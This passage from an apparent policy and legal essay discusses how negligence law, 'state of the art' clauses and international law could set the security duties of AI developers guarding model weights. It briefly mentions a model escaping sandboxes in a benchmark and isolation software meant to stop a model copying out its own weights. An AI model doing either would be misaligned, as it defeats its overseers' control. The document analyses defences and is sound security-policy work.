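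Better design could also reduce the burden of security. Thiergart and colleagues want security standards for AI data centres to be "productivity-optimised". A developer could keep the weights of its most dangerous model in a restricted cluster and let most of its researchers experiment on smaller models elsewhere. RAND's SL5 design covers facilities for running finished models, where operators need to change much less from day to day than researchers do during training. The burden of SL4 or SL5 would then fall on a small part of the company's work, and the estimate in the fourth step should cover only that part.

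## Is what AI companies already do good enough?

A developer accused of weak security can reply that its competitors do no more. Lawyers call what firms in a trade usually do *industry custom*. In American negligence law, custom is evidence of how careful a firm should be, but a trade cannot set its own standard. The leading case involves two tugboats whose radios didn't work.

### The *Hooper* and the *Montrose*

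On 7 March 1928, the tugs *T. J. Hooper* and *Montrose* left Hampton Roads in Virginia, each towing three barges of coal. Around midnight on 8 March they passed the Delaware Breakwater, a sheltered anchorage, in fair weather. The next day a gale caught them near Atlantic City. The last barge in each tow began to leak, and both barges sank on 10 March after their crews got off.

Four other tugs that had left with similar loads on the same afternoon took shelter at the breakwater on 8 March. Three of their masters testified that they had heard the weather reports the government broadcast by radio from Arlington. The radio on the *Hooper* was practically useless, and the one on the *Montrose* was a home-made set in poor order. Both belonged to the tugs' masters, and the tug owner had neither supplied nor checked them. At the trial, one of these two masters admitted that he would certainly have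 taken shelter if he had heard the reports, and the other that he quite likely would have.

The barges were in poor condition too. One had leaked at least a foot of water a day before the voyage, and the other was carrying too much coal. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the trial judge, Coxe (1931), therefore held both the barge owner and the tug owner liable to the owners of the coal, and made the tug owner pay half the value of the lost barges.

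The tug owner argued that it had no duty to carry a radio, and no statute required one on a tug of this kind. Judge Coxe replied that the standard changes as knowledge and equipment improve, and he relied heavily on custom. A captain who testified for the tugs estimated that 90% of coastwise tugs carried radios. Masters often owned the radios, but Coxe considered their use almost universal and held that the tug owner should have supplied a working one.

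Learned Hand wrote the Second Circuit's opinion on appeal, *The Tj Hooper* (1932), 15 years before he set out his formula in the *Anna C* case. He upheld the trial court's result but described the custom differently. He found that only one towing line supplied radios to its tugs, while the rest relied on their crews to supply them. The tug owner could therefore say that it followed the practice of most of the trade.

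Hand did not treat this as decisive. He wrote that reasonable prudence is usually the same as common prudence, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that the courts make the final decision. A suitable radio cost little and was fairly reliable with maintenance. A master could use it to learn of dangers he could not discover any other way, and a tug towing half a mile of heavy barges had little power to manoeuvre once a storm arrived.

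Hand's best-known remark is that some precautions are so imperative that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". He did not need to go that far to decide the case. Practice was divided, so he could hold that those who thought a radio necessary were right and "the others too slack". *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the liability of AI developers, says that going without a radio was common practice. That is fair in that most owners did not supply radios, but most tugs carried one if the captain's figure of 90% is anywhere near right.

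The disagreement between Coxe and Hand matters for model weights because whether an industry seems to have a custom can depend on how one describes the practice. Suppose most developers require a second person's approval before an employee can open the weights, but half of them exempt their senior researchers, an exemption so large that the control may provide little security. One expert could testify that the control is standard in the industry, and another that much of the industry has no working version of it.

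### Evidence, but not the test

The rule predates the *Hooper*. Hand cited *Texas & Pacific Railway v. Behymer*, a 1903 case in which a railway worker fell after his employer sent him onto the icy tops of freight cars. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the US Supreme Court that what people usually do may be evidence of what they ought to do, but reasonable prudence sets the standard whether or not people usually meet it.

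American courts still apply this rule outside shipping. In *Charter Communications v. County of Santa Cruz* (2002), a federal appeals court cited the *Hooper* case for the point that an entire industry may be negligent, so its custom is only some evidence of what is reasonable. A federal court in Wisconsin cited the *Hooper* case again in 2023, in a suit against the machinery maker Caterpillar.

Custom is more useful against a firm that falls below it. If most competitors already take a precaution, the firm cannot easily claim that nobody knew of it, that it doesn't work in practice or that it costs too much. The firm may still have a good explanation, such as a different protection that works equally well. The injured party must also show that the missing precaution would have made a difference. In the *Hooper*, the masters' admissions largely settled that point. It would be much harder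 to prove after a theft of weights, because the injured party probably couldn't get the thief's testimony about which control would have stopped the theft.

### Why doctors can usually rely on custom

Medicine is the main exception. Courts usually judge doctors by the customary practice of their profession, so a doctor who followed it will normally win even if a jury thinks that practice was too lax.

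In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington rejected this approach. An ophthalmologist had not tested a 32-year-old patient for glaucoma, which can cause blindness, because the profession did not routinely test people under 40. The court held him liable anyway. Courts and legislatures in several states reacted unfavourably, which suggests that the exception holds firmly despite the decision.

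AI developers might ask courts to defer to their accepted practices, as with doctors, since judges probably know as little about protecting weights as they do about medicine. But doctors train for years in a common body of practice, need a licence and owe a duty to each patient. No comparable profession exists for guarding model weights. The experts RAND consulted could not agree on what security above SL3 should involve, so a court would struggle to find an accepted practice to defer to at those levels.

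### Is the developers' custom worth following?

Courts have good reasons to defer to custom elsewhere in negligence law. People in a trade know which precautions work and what they cost, whereas a jury judges a single accident in hindsight. Deferring to custom also lets firms know in advance what courts will expect of them. In an article on the jury's role in negligence cases, Solomon proposes presumptive rules under which courts would defer to signs of social norms such as custom, statutes and the market.

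The argument from practical knowledge has some force for frontier AI, because a developer's security staff know which controls researchers will tolerate and which they will find ways around. But a trade learns what works partly from its losses. A tug owner knows when a barge has sunk, while a developer may never learn that someone has copied its weights, so a weak practice can survive for years after it has failed. There are also so few frontier developers that one or two could change what counts as usual practice.

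Secrecy makes custom much less predictable. Anthropic leaves some details out of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of its safety goals, to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. That is sensible, but if every developer does the same, none of them can know what the others do. As a partial remedy, Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers leave sensitive details out of public documents but make them available to auditors or to organisations that share security information. An auditor who had examined the security of several companies could then describe the usual practice to a court without publishing any one company's defences.

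Competition may also keep the industry's usual security standards too low. Kierans and colleagues argue that competition rewards companies for racing ahead at the expense of safety. If all the companies save money on security in the same way, that lower level of security becomes the industry custom.

The victims also differ. The barge owner had a contract with the tug company, and the coal's owners had contracts with the barge owner. They could at least have asked about radios or hired a better-equipped company, so the usual practice partly reflected what customers would pay for. A hospital that criminals attack with a stolen model has no contract with the developer and never had a chance to ask about its security. Probably the best reason not to let the developers' custom set the legal standard is that the people most at risk had no part in forming it.

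### What developers have promised

Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of its weight security. It grades its safeguards on its own scale, AI Safety Levels (ASL), whose numbers do not match RAND's. It describes ASL-2 security as a defence against opportunistic theft, and ASL-3 as suitable against sophisticated non-state attackers. It adopted ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before it had determined whether the model needed that much protection.

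In its report on the change, Anthropic described more than 100 new controls. An employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Software on staff devices blocks programs that the company has not approved. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It called this control preliminary and expected the limits to become tight enough only over time. About 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles, just within the 5% to 10% range that the standard anticipated.

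Under Hand's reasoning, a court would probably treat two-person approval differently from the limit on outgoing data. Anthropic discussed two-person approval publicly in July 2023, and RAND included a similar control in its list for SL3. A developer that still lacked it for a dangerous model in 2026 would look a lot like the tug owner. The limit on outgoing data was experimental in May 2025, so a court could hardly have faulted other developers for lacking it then, though that excuse gets weaker as the technology matures.

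Anthropic also acknowledged that many of its controls follow the practice of other security-conscious organisations. A court could therefore compare an AI developer with those organisations as well as with other AI developers. If banks or defence contractors routinely take a precaution to guard their secrets, a developer gains little by showing that its competitors don't.

The other large developers have made different kinds of promises. Google DeepMind recommends security levels adapted from RAND's, from SL2+ to SL4, depending on what a model can do. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires security controls for models that it rates High, but does not tie those controls to a RAND level. In its February 2025 framework, Meta promises to protect its most dangerous models from hacking and theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. In August 2025, xAI claimed that its security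 could stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models.

These promises are hard to reduce to one custom. Meta's wording lets commercial considerations limit the protection, while xAI's describes an outcome but not the controls that would produce it. When the companies name an attacker, it is usually a criminal or another non-state thief. If their custom were the legal standard, protection against states would mostly be optional, even for a model like Astra that a state would want.

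### The attackers outside ASL-3

The attackers that Anthropic means ASL-3 to stop include hacktivists, criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, "basic insiders", and state-sponsored groups whose attacks are not aimed at Anthropic in particular. Anthropic excludes states themselves, groups with comparable skill, sophisticated insiders, and any insider working under a state's influence.

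These exclusions make ASL-3 narrower than RAND's SL3, which should stop insiders such as a senior researcher. Anthropic's two-person approval would still hinder even skilled insiders, but the company does not promise that its defences would be enough to stop them.

Anthropic widened the exclusion for insiders in the same month that it adopted ASL-3. According to Anthropic's (2026) policy history, the earlier version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", while the version of 14 May 2025 excluded both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised ones. The company called this a minor revision, and it may have been an honest correction of a promise that was too broad. The change also shows why a court should hesitate to treat a company's own policy as the standard of care, because the company can lower that standard when it becomes difficult to meet.

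In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and moved its detailed safety goals into the roadmap. The company says it will try not to make those goals less ambitious merely because it cannot carry them out. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that the roadmap contains public goals, not commitments. That difference matters less to a court than to a critic, because a public goal is still decent evidence that the developer knew of a precaution and thought it worth pursuing. It is poor evidence, though, that the developer has taken the precaution.

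### How reviewers scored the promises

Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risk management, scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 weighted criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

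These scores do not measure how hard it would be to steal a model. Weight security is only one part of the assessment, which also covers matters such as who makes decisions and whether anyone audits them. The researchers scored what companies had written rather than what they did, so a company with good security and a vague policy would do badly. They also looked more at whether a commitment was present than at its quality, and they acknowledge that the scoring involves judgment.

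Companies may have a reason to keep their written promises vague. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. A lawyer might well advise a developer to promise less than it intends to do. The written promises could then understate what companies actually do, although companies can also fall short of them.

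The reviewers' most useful figure for a negligence case is probably 54%, three times the median, which is what a company would score if it adopted the best commitment any company in the group had made on each criterion. Comparing companies this way resembles Hand's comparison between the owners who thought radios necessary and the owners who didn't. If one company has committed to a precaution, the others cannot easily call it impossible. But a written commitment is weaker evidence than a working radio, and no company has made all of these commitments together.

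### How secure are the developers now?

Nobody outside the companies knows for certain. In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few of the most advanced might be starting on parts of SL4, while others were much further behind. She stressed that this was her own estimate and that none of it was public.

Thiergart is well placed to judge because her task force works with people from the industry. She also leads an effort to raise security, so she may be inclined to notice what is missing. Her estimate is more than a year old, and companies have strengthened their protections since. Even so, it roughly fits what Anthropic has said. The company promises protection against most non-state thieves and concedes that a determined state might get through.

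Thiergart also said in the talk that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, although she expected companies to scale this back. This is more damaging than the overall estimate, because a developer that stored a frontier model's weights this way would not even meet SL2. However, she named no company, and the models may not have been dangerous ones.

### What custom can prove

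Suppose a criminal gang steals a dangerous model from a developer that let any researcher copy the weights without a second person's approval. If the developer's main competitors all required approval, a court would have strong evidence of carelessness. The developer could still try to show that it had an equally good safeguard instead, or that the gang would have succeeded anyway.

Now suppose that a foreign intelligence agency steals a similar model from a developer that had every protection its competitors had. Matching its competitors might help the developer against a claim that it ignored some obvious precaution, but it would not show that the industry's protection was adequate for a model that states were likely to want. The court would still have to ask whether better protection was available and worth its burden.

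The arbitrators in the *Alabama* case likewise refused to judge Britain by the care that governments ordinarily take. If a state supervised its developers only by checking that each was as careful as the others, it would be relying on much the same argument that the arbitrators rejected.

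## What do "state of the art" clauses demand?

A legislature that doesn't want developers' usual practices to set the standard can list required controls in a statute, but lists go out of date. If the European Union had listed the acceptable ways of protecting data in 2016, it could not have included AI chips that keep a model's weights encrypted while the model runs, because nobody sold them yet. Ten years later, a company could have complied with that list without using any protection developed since 2016.

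Many statutes therefore refer to the "state of the art", which roughly means the best proven measures available at the time. The duty then changes with the technology, without new legislation. ITLOS's Seabed Chamber similarly accepted that new knowledge can make old measures inadequate. But a developer cannot find out from the statute alone which measures it has to install.

### Three European laws

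Article 32 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, requires organisations that handle personal data to ensure "a level of security appropriate to the risk". They must take into account the state of the art, the costs of implementation, the purposes of the processing, and how likely and severe the harm to people would be. Because the state of the art is only one of these factors, an organisation may leave out the newest measure if it is expensive and a leak would do little harm. The article also names a few measures, such as encryption and regular testing, but requires them only "as appropriate".

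The GDPR would cover weights only insofar as they contain personal data, and lawyers disagree about whether they do. It is more useful as a model for drafting a law on weights.

Article 21 of the European Union's NIS2 directive, a 2022 cybersecurity law, applies to "essential and important" organisations, including cloud providers and data centres. It uses much the same formula but adds a minimum list of ten measures, including incident handling, supplier checks and, where appropriate, requiring more than a password to log in. A covered company therefore cannot use the vagueness of "state of the art" as an excuse for having no plan for incidents.

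NIS2 also defines the relevant harm more broadly than the GDPR, which is about risks to people's rights and freedoms. Under NIS2, assessing whether measures are proportionate includes considering an incident's "societal and economic impact", which is closer to the danger from stolen weights.

The EU's AI Act uses the phrase more narrowly. Article 55, which covers the most capable general-purpose models, requires developers to evaluate them with methods that reflect the state of the art. For security, it requires only an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

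The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to these duties, also applies the phrase to security. Developers that sign it recognise that appropriate measures will often mean "at least the state of the art", unless something less advanced can conclusively rule out the risk. This is stricter than the GDPR, because the state of the art is the usual requirement and developers must justify doing less. In 2025, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

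The Code also requires each developer to name the attackers it intends to stop. The list must include insiders and outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Apart from the currency, RAND uses the same figures for OC3, so the Code's minimum is close to the outcome that SL3 describes. The developer must add any other attackers it should expect, which for a model like Astra would almost certainly include states.

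### The German ladder

German law distinguishes three standards that an English speaker might all call "state of the art". The Constitutional Court explained the differences in its 1978 ruling on the Kalkar nuclear reactor. No German court appears to have applied them to model weights, so the examples in the last column are only a judgement about where each measure belongs.

| Standard | What it requires | Example for weights |
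|---|---|---|
| Generally accepted rules of technology | What most practitioners accept and have tested in practice | Encrypting stored weights |
| State of the art | Advanced measures that work in practice, even if few firms use them | Buying hardware that keeps weights encrypted in memory while the model runs |
| State of science and technology | What the latest scientific knowledge shows to be necessary | AI chips that protect weights without trusting the computer around them, even from a thief who opens the chip |

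The lowest standard is the easiest to prove, because a court can ask what practitioners generally accept. But it is close to industry custom and shares its weakness. The owner of the *T. J. Hooper* might have escaped liability under it, since most owners did not supply radios. That defence would probably fail under the middle standard, because suitable radios were on sale and worked. However, the middle standard requires judges to decide which engineers are right when they disagree about whether a new measure is ready.

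The highest standard appears in Germany's Atomic Energy Act, for dangers so serious that ordinary engineering practice is not a sufficient guide.

The German text of the GDPR uses the middle term, *Stand der Technik*. The European Commission's Code defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Because it includes research, this definition is closer to the highest German standard, so a developer could meet *Stand der Technik* and still fall short of the Code's definition. A statute on weights should specify which meaning applies, because the choice could determine whether developers need hardware they can order today or hardware that exists only in a laboratory.

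### The Bulgarian tax agency

In July 2019, Bulgarian media revealed that hackers had broken into the national tax agency and published the personal data of more than six million people. Several hundred of them sued. One, known as VB, asked for 1,000 leva (about €510) because she feared that someone might misuse her data, or even blackmail or kidnap her. The agency replied that it had taken the necessary precautions and that criminals had carried out the attack. The first court dismissed her claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency's security was deficient.

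Her appeal led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21, 2023). The case note *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024) calls it the Court's first judgment specifically on those requirements.

The Court held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate. The GDPR sets up a system for managing risk and is not meant to eliminate breaches. This is much like what international law calls an obligation of conduct.

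But the Court also held that the organisation must prove that its measures were appropriate. If victims had to prove the opposite, their right to compensation would lose much of its effect. An organisation also does not escape liability just because outsiders carried out the attack. If it failed to protect the data properly, it must show that the failure did not cause the victim's damage.

A national court must first identify the risks, including how likely and severe they are, and then check whether the measures suit them, given the state of the art and the cost. The Court of Justice of the European Union required judges to examine what the measures were, how the organisation applied them and how well they worked in practice, so a good written policy is not enough.

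The Court has since applied similar reasoning to mistakes by staff. In *MediaMarktSaturn* (January 2024), employees gave a customer's documents to the wrong person. The Court held that this did not in itself prove inadequate security. In *juris* (April 2024), it held that an organisation cannot avoid liability merely by blaming someone who acted under its authority. By analogy, a developer whose engineer leaked the weights would not automatically be at fault, but saying that the engineer broke the rules would not be a sufficient defence.

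Putting the burden of proof on the developer would help a great deal with weights, because the developer holds nearly all the evidence about its security. A hospital attacked with a stolen model, for example, could not find out who had access to the weight files. But the Court based its rule on the wording of the GDPR, which makes organisations accountable for showing that they comply. The rule would not automatically apply to an ordinary negligence claim, and in *Pulp Mills* the ICJ declined to reverse the burden between states. A legislature that wanted the rule for weights would have to write it into law.

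The Court also said that a judge need not always order an expert's report on whether an organisation's security measures were appropriate, since a recent review by an independent authority may make one unnecessary. But the judge may not simply accept an expert's conclusion. A developer could therefore show its security to a regulator in confidence and later rely on the regulator's review, provided the review was recent and the court could still reach its own view.

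In *The GDPR as a cyber risk management system*, Porcedda (2024) describes the Court's approach to data breaches as cautious. The Court did not say when a new measure becomes part of the state of the art, which may be the hardest question for model weights.

### Keeping weights encrypted during use

*Confidential computing* is one measure partway through this change. Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, but a processor has to decrypt them to calculate with them. Someone who controls the machine at that moment may be able to copy them from its memory.

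RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains how special hardware reduces this danger. An isolated part of the system encrypts data before storing them in memory and decrypts them only for calculations. This should protect the data even if an attacker has taken over the operating system.

In 2024, part of this was still research. According to Irregular's summary, RAND's report that year recommended confidential computing for SL4 and SL5 only "when available". Thiergart and colleagues describe Ascend-CC, a research design from the same year, in which the AI chip controls access to its own memory and so does not have to trust the computer's main processor.

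Anthropic and Irregular later published a reference design for running a model on confidential hardware, which they called a sketch. It was not a full security review of a working system. A developer's next step would be to pilot the design with one model and measure how much the protection slows it down. Under a clause like Article 32, that slowdown would count as part of the cost.

Developers can now buy much of what they need. *Required Capabilities*, part of NVIDIA's technical documentation, describes how a system should unlock the weights. The main processor and the AI chip first produce fresh evidence of their software and settings. A separate service compares this evidence with an approved policy and releases the key to the weights only if the two match. The threats this design should stop include an administrator trying to read the protected memory, according to NVIDIA's *Trust &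 Threat Model*.

The products still have gaps. Thiergart and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the main processor for some of the protection, and that commercial vendors exclude physical attacks from the threats they plan for. RAND's guide repeats a claim by Vaultody, which stores digital assets for customers, that such hardware is "tamper-proof against physical access", but this deserves little weight if the vendors do not plan for physical attacks.

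In a 2026 survey by Gekker and colleagues, experts ranked confidential computing for weights and other key components fourth among the most important security projects, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. These high rankings suggest that developers had not yet finished either project.

### When does leaving it out become a fault?

Suppose a developer runs a dangerous model without confidential computing, and an intruder takes over the server and copies the weights from its memory.

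If this had happened in early 2024, the developer would have had a good defence. Confidential computing was new for AI chips, and even RAND's demanding recommendation applied only once the technology was available. By October 2026 that defence is much weaker. If the developer's chips supported confidential computing but the developer had left it switched off, a court would want to know why. The developer might show that the feature made the model too slow to use, or that another protection worked as well. Otherwise, leaving it off would probably be a fault if the model warranted SL4.

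The security that a "state of the art" clause demands still depends on the risk. RAND lists confidential computing at SL4, so a developer whose model needed only SL3 could reasonably decide that it isn't worth the cost. The European Commission's Code likewise lists confidential computing "as appropriate", and a developer may use a different measure that achieves the same objective.

Suppose the developer's chips were too old to support it. No developer can replace a whole data centre in a week, so a court should allow a reasonable time. But the developer chose those chips, perhaps when better protected ones were already on sale. In that case, the fault might lie in the purchase, years before the theft. Thiergart and colleagues say that hardware security features take years to develop, and that organisations have to approach chip makers while the chips are still being designed. For a very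 large customer, diligence could therefore include asking for a feature that nobody yet sells.

The result would be different if an employee had stolen the weights by attaching probes to the chip. Current products are not designed to stop this, so using them might have made no difference. Under the reasoning in C-340/21, the developer could avoid liability for not using them by proving that this did not cause the damage.

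A security measure becomes obligatory at different times for different developers. The date depends on whether the measure works against the relevant attack, whether the developer can obtain it, whether the model is dangerous enough to justify the cost, and whether there has been time to install it. A product's first sale is important evidence, but it doesn't settle the date for every developer.

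### Attackers and defenders with AI

AI may shorten this process for software, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. OpenAI's ExploitBench gives models roughly the information an attacker has on the day an update is released, and GPT-6 Astra did well on it, even with flaws too new to be in its training data. If attackers get similar tools, a developer that installs updates monthly will leave its systems exposed for much longer than it takes to write an attack.

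The European Commission's Code requires "regular software updates", and a court could reasonably read "regular" more strictly in 2026 than in 2025. However, ExploitBench is a laboratory test and does not show how fast ordinary criminals work now.

Isolation software, which is meant to keep a program from reaching the rest of a system, may become outdated just as quickly, since Astra broke many more targets in OpenAI's Sandbox Bench than the model before it. The Code lists such software as a defence against a model that tries to copy its own weights out. A developer that tested its isolation against last year's model would have poor evidence that it still works.

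Defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws in their own code. If a developer relies on automated reviews for software that can reach unreleased weights, the Code requires those reviews to be at least as good as the best the developer uses for other sensitive code. A developer that started using a strong AI reviewer for its payment system could not keep relying on an older, weaker tool to review software that can reach its unreleased weights.

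Hardware changes more slowly. AI might help engineers design a safer chip, but a factory still has to make it and the developer still has to install it. The time a developer can reasonably take may therefore shrink to days for a software update but remain years for new chips. That makes temporary measures more important, such as limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights.

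### Vagueness, hindsight and small firms

Developers can fairly complain that "state of the art" does not tell them what to do, but guidance that specifies measures as of a given date resolves much of this complaint. The European Commission's Code, published in July 2025, lists specific measures, down to the strength of the encryption, and states the purpose of each. A developer can replace an outdated measure with another that serves the same purpose. It must also reassess its safety and security framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think its protections are becoming much less effective. Given how much changed between one OpenAI model and the next, the requirement to reassess sooner will probably matter more than the yearly deadline.

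Hindsight is a more serious problem. After a theft, people look at the one control that would have stopped it, and a measure that was new at the time may be common by the trial. A court should judge the developer by what was available and known when it made its choices, and records from that time help. A developer that has signed the Code must describe its security measures to the EU's AI Office and explain how they meet its goal before it puts a model on the market. If it had rejected a measure for good reasons, it could point to an explanation it wrote before the theft.

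The largest firms may also set a standard that smaller ones cannot afford. In NIS2, proportionality depends partly on an organisation's size, and the European Union's *NIS 2 Directive, Preamble 81-90* calls for weighing cost and risk to avoid disproportionate burdens. The Code may exempt small AI developers from some reporting and let them write shorter reports, but it holds them to the same commitment on weight security as larger ones. That seems right if the standard is based on the danger to others. The Code does exempt any model that is less capable than one anyone can already download, which will help many small developers more than a looser standard based on size would.

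Small firms also benefit when a security measure becomes a product. Few of them could have designed confidential hardware with a chip maker, but they can rent it from a cloud provider.

A state-of-the-art clause can also discourage large firms from improving their security. If a developer invents a better protection and publishes it, a regulator may soon require everyone to use it, including the inventor at all its older sites. Engineers who know how to do better may therefore say nothing, which German environmental lawyers call the "chief engineers' cartel of silence". The risk is probably smaller for confidential computing, because chip makers want customers to know what their products can do. It is greater for protections that a developer builds for itself and does not want to sell.

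## Can diligence require security that no one can yet achieve?

A regulator that graded a model's risk and weighed the burden of securing it could conclude that the weights need SL5, the level meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. In 2024, RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". If that is still true, the developer would have a legal duty it cannot meet.

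One answer is that diligence requires only what can be done, so the developer should get as close to SL5 as it can and proceed. The other is that nobody has to build such a model, so a developer that cannot secure it should wait or do less with it.

### How far away is SL5?

The obstacle in 2024 was mostly engineering. RAND's SL5 list excluded measures that needed novel research, but companies still had to develop many of those it included. RAND did not think the products then on sale could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. It recommended developing a sealed device that could hold and run a model, like those banks use to guard encryption keys. Two years later, Gekker and colleagues listed such a device as still unfinished. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

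RAND is now more optimistic about purpose-built sites that only run finished models. Training is harder to protect. Under the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, the weights stay inside a single building, and any transfer too large for the narrow outgoing connection has to travel on encrypted disks. This might not be possible for a developer that trains one model across several data centres, because the centres constantly exchange updates. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that couriers could carry the updates once a day, but they call the idea speculative.

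Thiergart and colleagues describe other gaps. Current chips cannot stop an attacker from combining individually permitted operations into a sequence that leaks data. Developers have no reliable way to detect malicious material that a sophisticated attacker has hidden in their training data. The group still aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029.

Nevo proposes a two-to-three-year national "sprint" coordinated by the White House. The government would own the finished data centres and run them in partnership with companies, as the US Department of Energy does with its national laboratories. American intelligence agencies and the military's Cyber Command would test important AI systems by attacking them every quarter, because commercial testers cannot imitate a state's attacks well enough.

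Neither timetable is binding, but both could matter in a later dispute. The acknowledgments in the SL5 draft include senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic who contributed to it. They may not endorse the draft, but neither company could easily claim in 2029 that it had not known which measures take years to prepare.

### Guarding a file that is in use all day

According to Nevo, no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a top state operation. Doing only one of these is much easier. For example, a model stored on a disk in a vault is fairly safe, but nobody can use it there.

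Some of RAND's experts doubted that any system could ever seriously hinder such an operation. Their doubt is understandable, because thousands of chips read the weights of a working model, technicians replace the chips that fail, and the developer keeps installing new software. The attacker has years to prepare and needs to succeed only once. It can bribe a technician or tamper with a part before delivery. The developer may also weaken its own defences, because strict isolation is inconvenient and staff will ask for exceptions.

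The best reply is that a physical limit on outgoing data would still slow the theft of such a large file. But the experts disagreed about this too. Some thought such limits were extremely useful and easy to work with, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely disrupt legitimate work.

The risk of theft also depends on how long the weights need protecting. Suppose, for illustration, that a state has a 10% chance each year of stealing a particular file. Over five years, the chance of theft is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. But if anyone can download an equally dangerous model after six months, the weights only need protecting for that long, and the chance of theft in that time is about 5%. This calculation somewhat understates the risk, because a spy who already works for the developer can start trying to steal each new model straight away.

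Thiergart and colleagues expect SL5 to be used mainly by a developer whose AI systems are close to doing its research for it. These systems would be valuable to the developer even if no customer ever used them. They could therefore run all day on an isolated network, where they would be easier to protect than a model that serves millions of people over the internet.

An obligation of conduct does not require a guarantee. The sceptics are probably right that nobody can guarantee the safety of a working model's weights against a top state, but that alone does not make a duty to protect them pointless.

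### Serbia and the means available

The main authority for the first answer is the *Bosnian Genocide* case. In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces murdered more than 7,000 men and boys at Srebrenica. The International Court of Justice (2007) did not find that Serbia had committed the genocide or been complicit in it, and then considered whether Serbia had breached its separate duty under the Genocide Convention to prevent the genocide.

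In paragraph 430, the court held that a state must use "all means reasonably available" to it to prevent genocide, but does not have to succeed. Those means depend on the state's distance from the events, its ties to the people involved and what the law allows it to do. Serbia had close political, military and financial links with the killers' leaders. It claimed to have been powerless, but the court found that it had not tried to do anything. The court held by 12 votes to three that Serbia had breached the duty.

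Serbia's claim resembles a government's claim that SL5 is impossible. The court also held that a state cannot defend itself by proving that it would have failed even if it had done everything in its power. One reason was that several states acting together might have succeeded.

Suppose a government allows a developer to protect a very dangerous model only at SL2, and a foreign agency steals it. Under the court's reasoning, the government could not escape responsibility by proving that the agency would have stolen the model even at SL4. This differs from an ordinary negligence suit, which fails if the missing precaution would not have prevented the harm.

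Causation still matters for compensation. The International Court of Justice declared that Serbia had broken the law but awarded Bosnia no money, because nobody could show with sufficient certainty that efforts by Serbia would have stopped the massacre. A state harmed by stolen weights might likewise win its case and receive no money.

The court limited its reasoning to the Genocide Convention, and few duties are as grave as preventing genocide. But in its 2001 commentary on hazardous activities, the International Law Commission also expected a state that cannot wholly prevent significant harm to make its best possible efforts to minimise the risk. So if SL5 is out of reach, the state still has a duty to make theft as unlikely as it reasonably can.

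The weakness of this answer is that developers can increase the danger faster than anyone can improve the security. If SL4 were the best available protection, a developer could keep training more dangerous models behind it and claim to be diligent each time.

### The Kalkar reactor

German nuclear law deals with this problem directly. In the 1970s, the authorities licensed the first stage of a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border. A neighbour challenged the licence, and an administrative court asked the Constitutional Court whether the Atomic Energy Act could lawfully permit such a reactor.

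In 1978 the Constitutional Court upheld the Act, which required precautions that met the state of science and technology, the strictest of the three German standards. The court explained that the authority may not grant the licence if a precaution is necessary according to the latest science but engineers cannot yet build it.

The court also rejected a demand for absolute safety, because it would rule out almost every licence for a technology. Some uncertainty remains even where experts consider harm practically impossible, and everyone has to bear that uncertainty.

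Theft by a state is not a remote possibility of that kind, as Anthropic concedes for Mythos 5. Under an AI licensing law worded like the Atomic Energy Act, a regulator that found SL5 necessary for a model would have reason to refuse the licence if the developer could not reach SL5.

The regulator would still have to decide whether SL5 was necessary, and experts disagree about what it takes to stop a top state from stealing model weights. In the Kalkar case, the court left such decisions, made under uncertainty, mainly to parliament and the government. The court was also interpreting a statute that parliament had chosen to make strict, so its ruling does not establish that every dangerous activity must wait until someone can make it safe.

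### Must a state ever stop an activity?

Argentina argued for a rule of this kind in the *Pulp Mills* case. It claimed that once it had objected to the mills, Uruguay could not build them until the International Court of Justice had ruled. Uruguay replied that this would let each country block projects essential to the other's development.

The court held that Uruguay could not build the mills, or authorise anyone else to build them, until it had notified Argentina and the negotiations required by their treaty were over. Uruguay claimed an exception for preliminary work such as the foundations, but the court treated that work as part of construction. The negotiations failed on 3 February 2006. In paragraphs 154 to 157, the court held that the treaty did not bar Uruguay from building after that date, so it could go ahead at its own risk.

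This counts only weakly against a general duty to wait. The court was interpreting a treaty about one river, and Argentina failed to prove that the mill polluted it. The court therefore ruled on what a state may do while its neighbour objects, not on whether a state may allow an activity that it knows nobody can adequately control.

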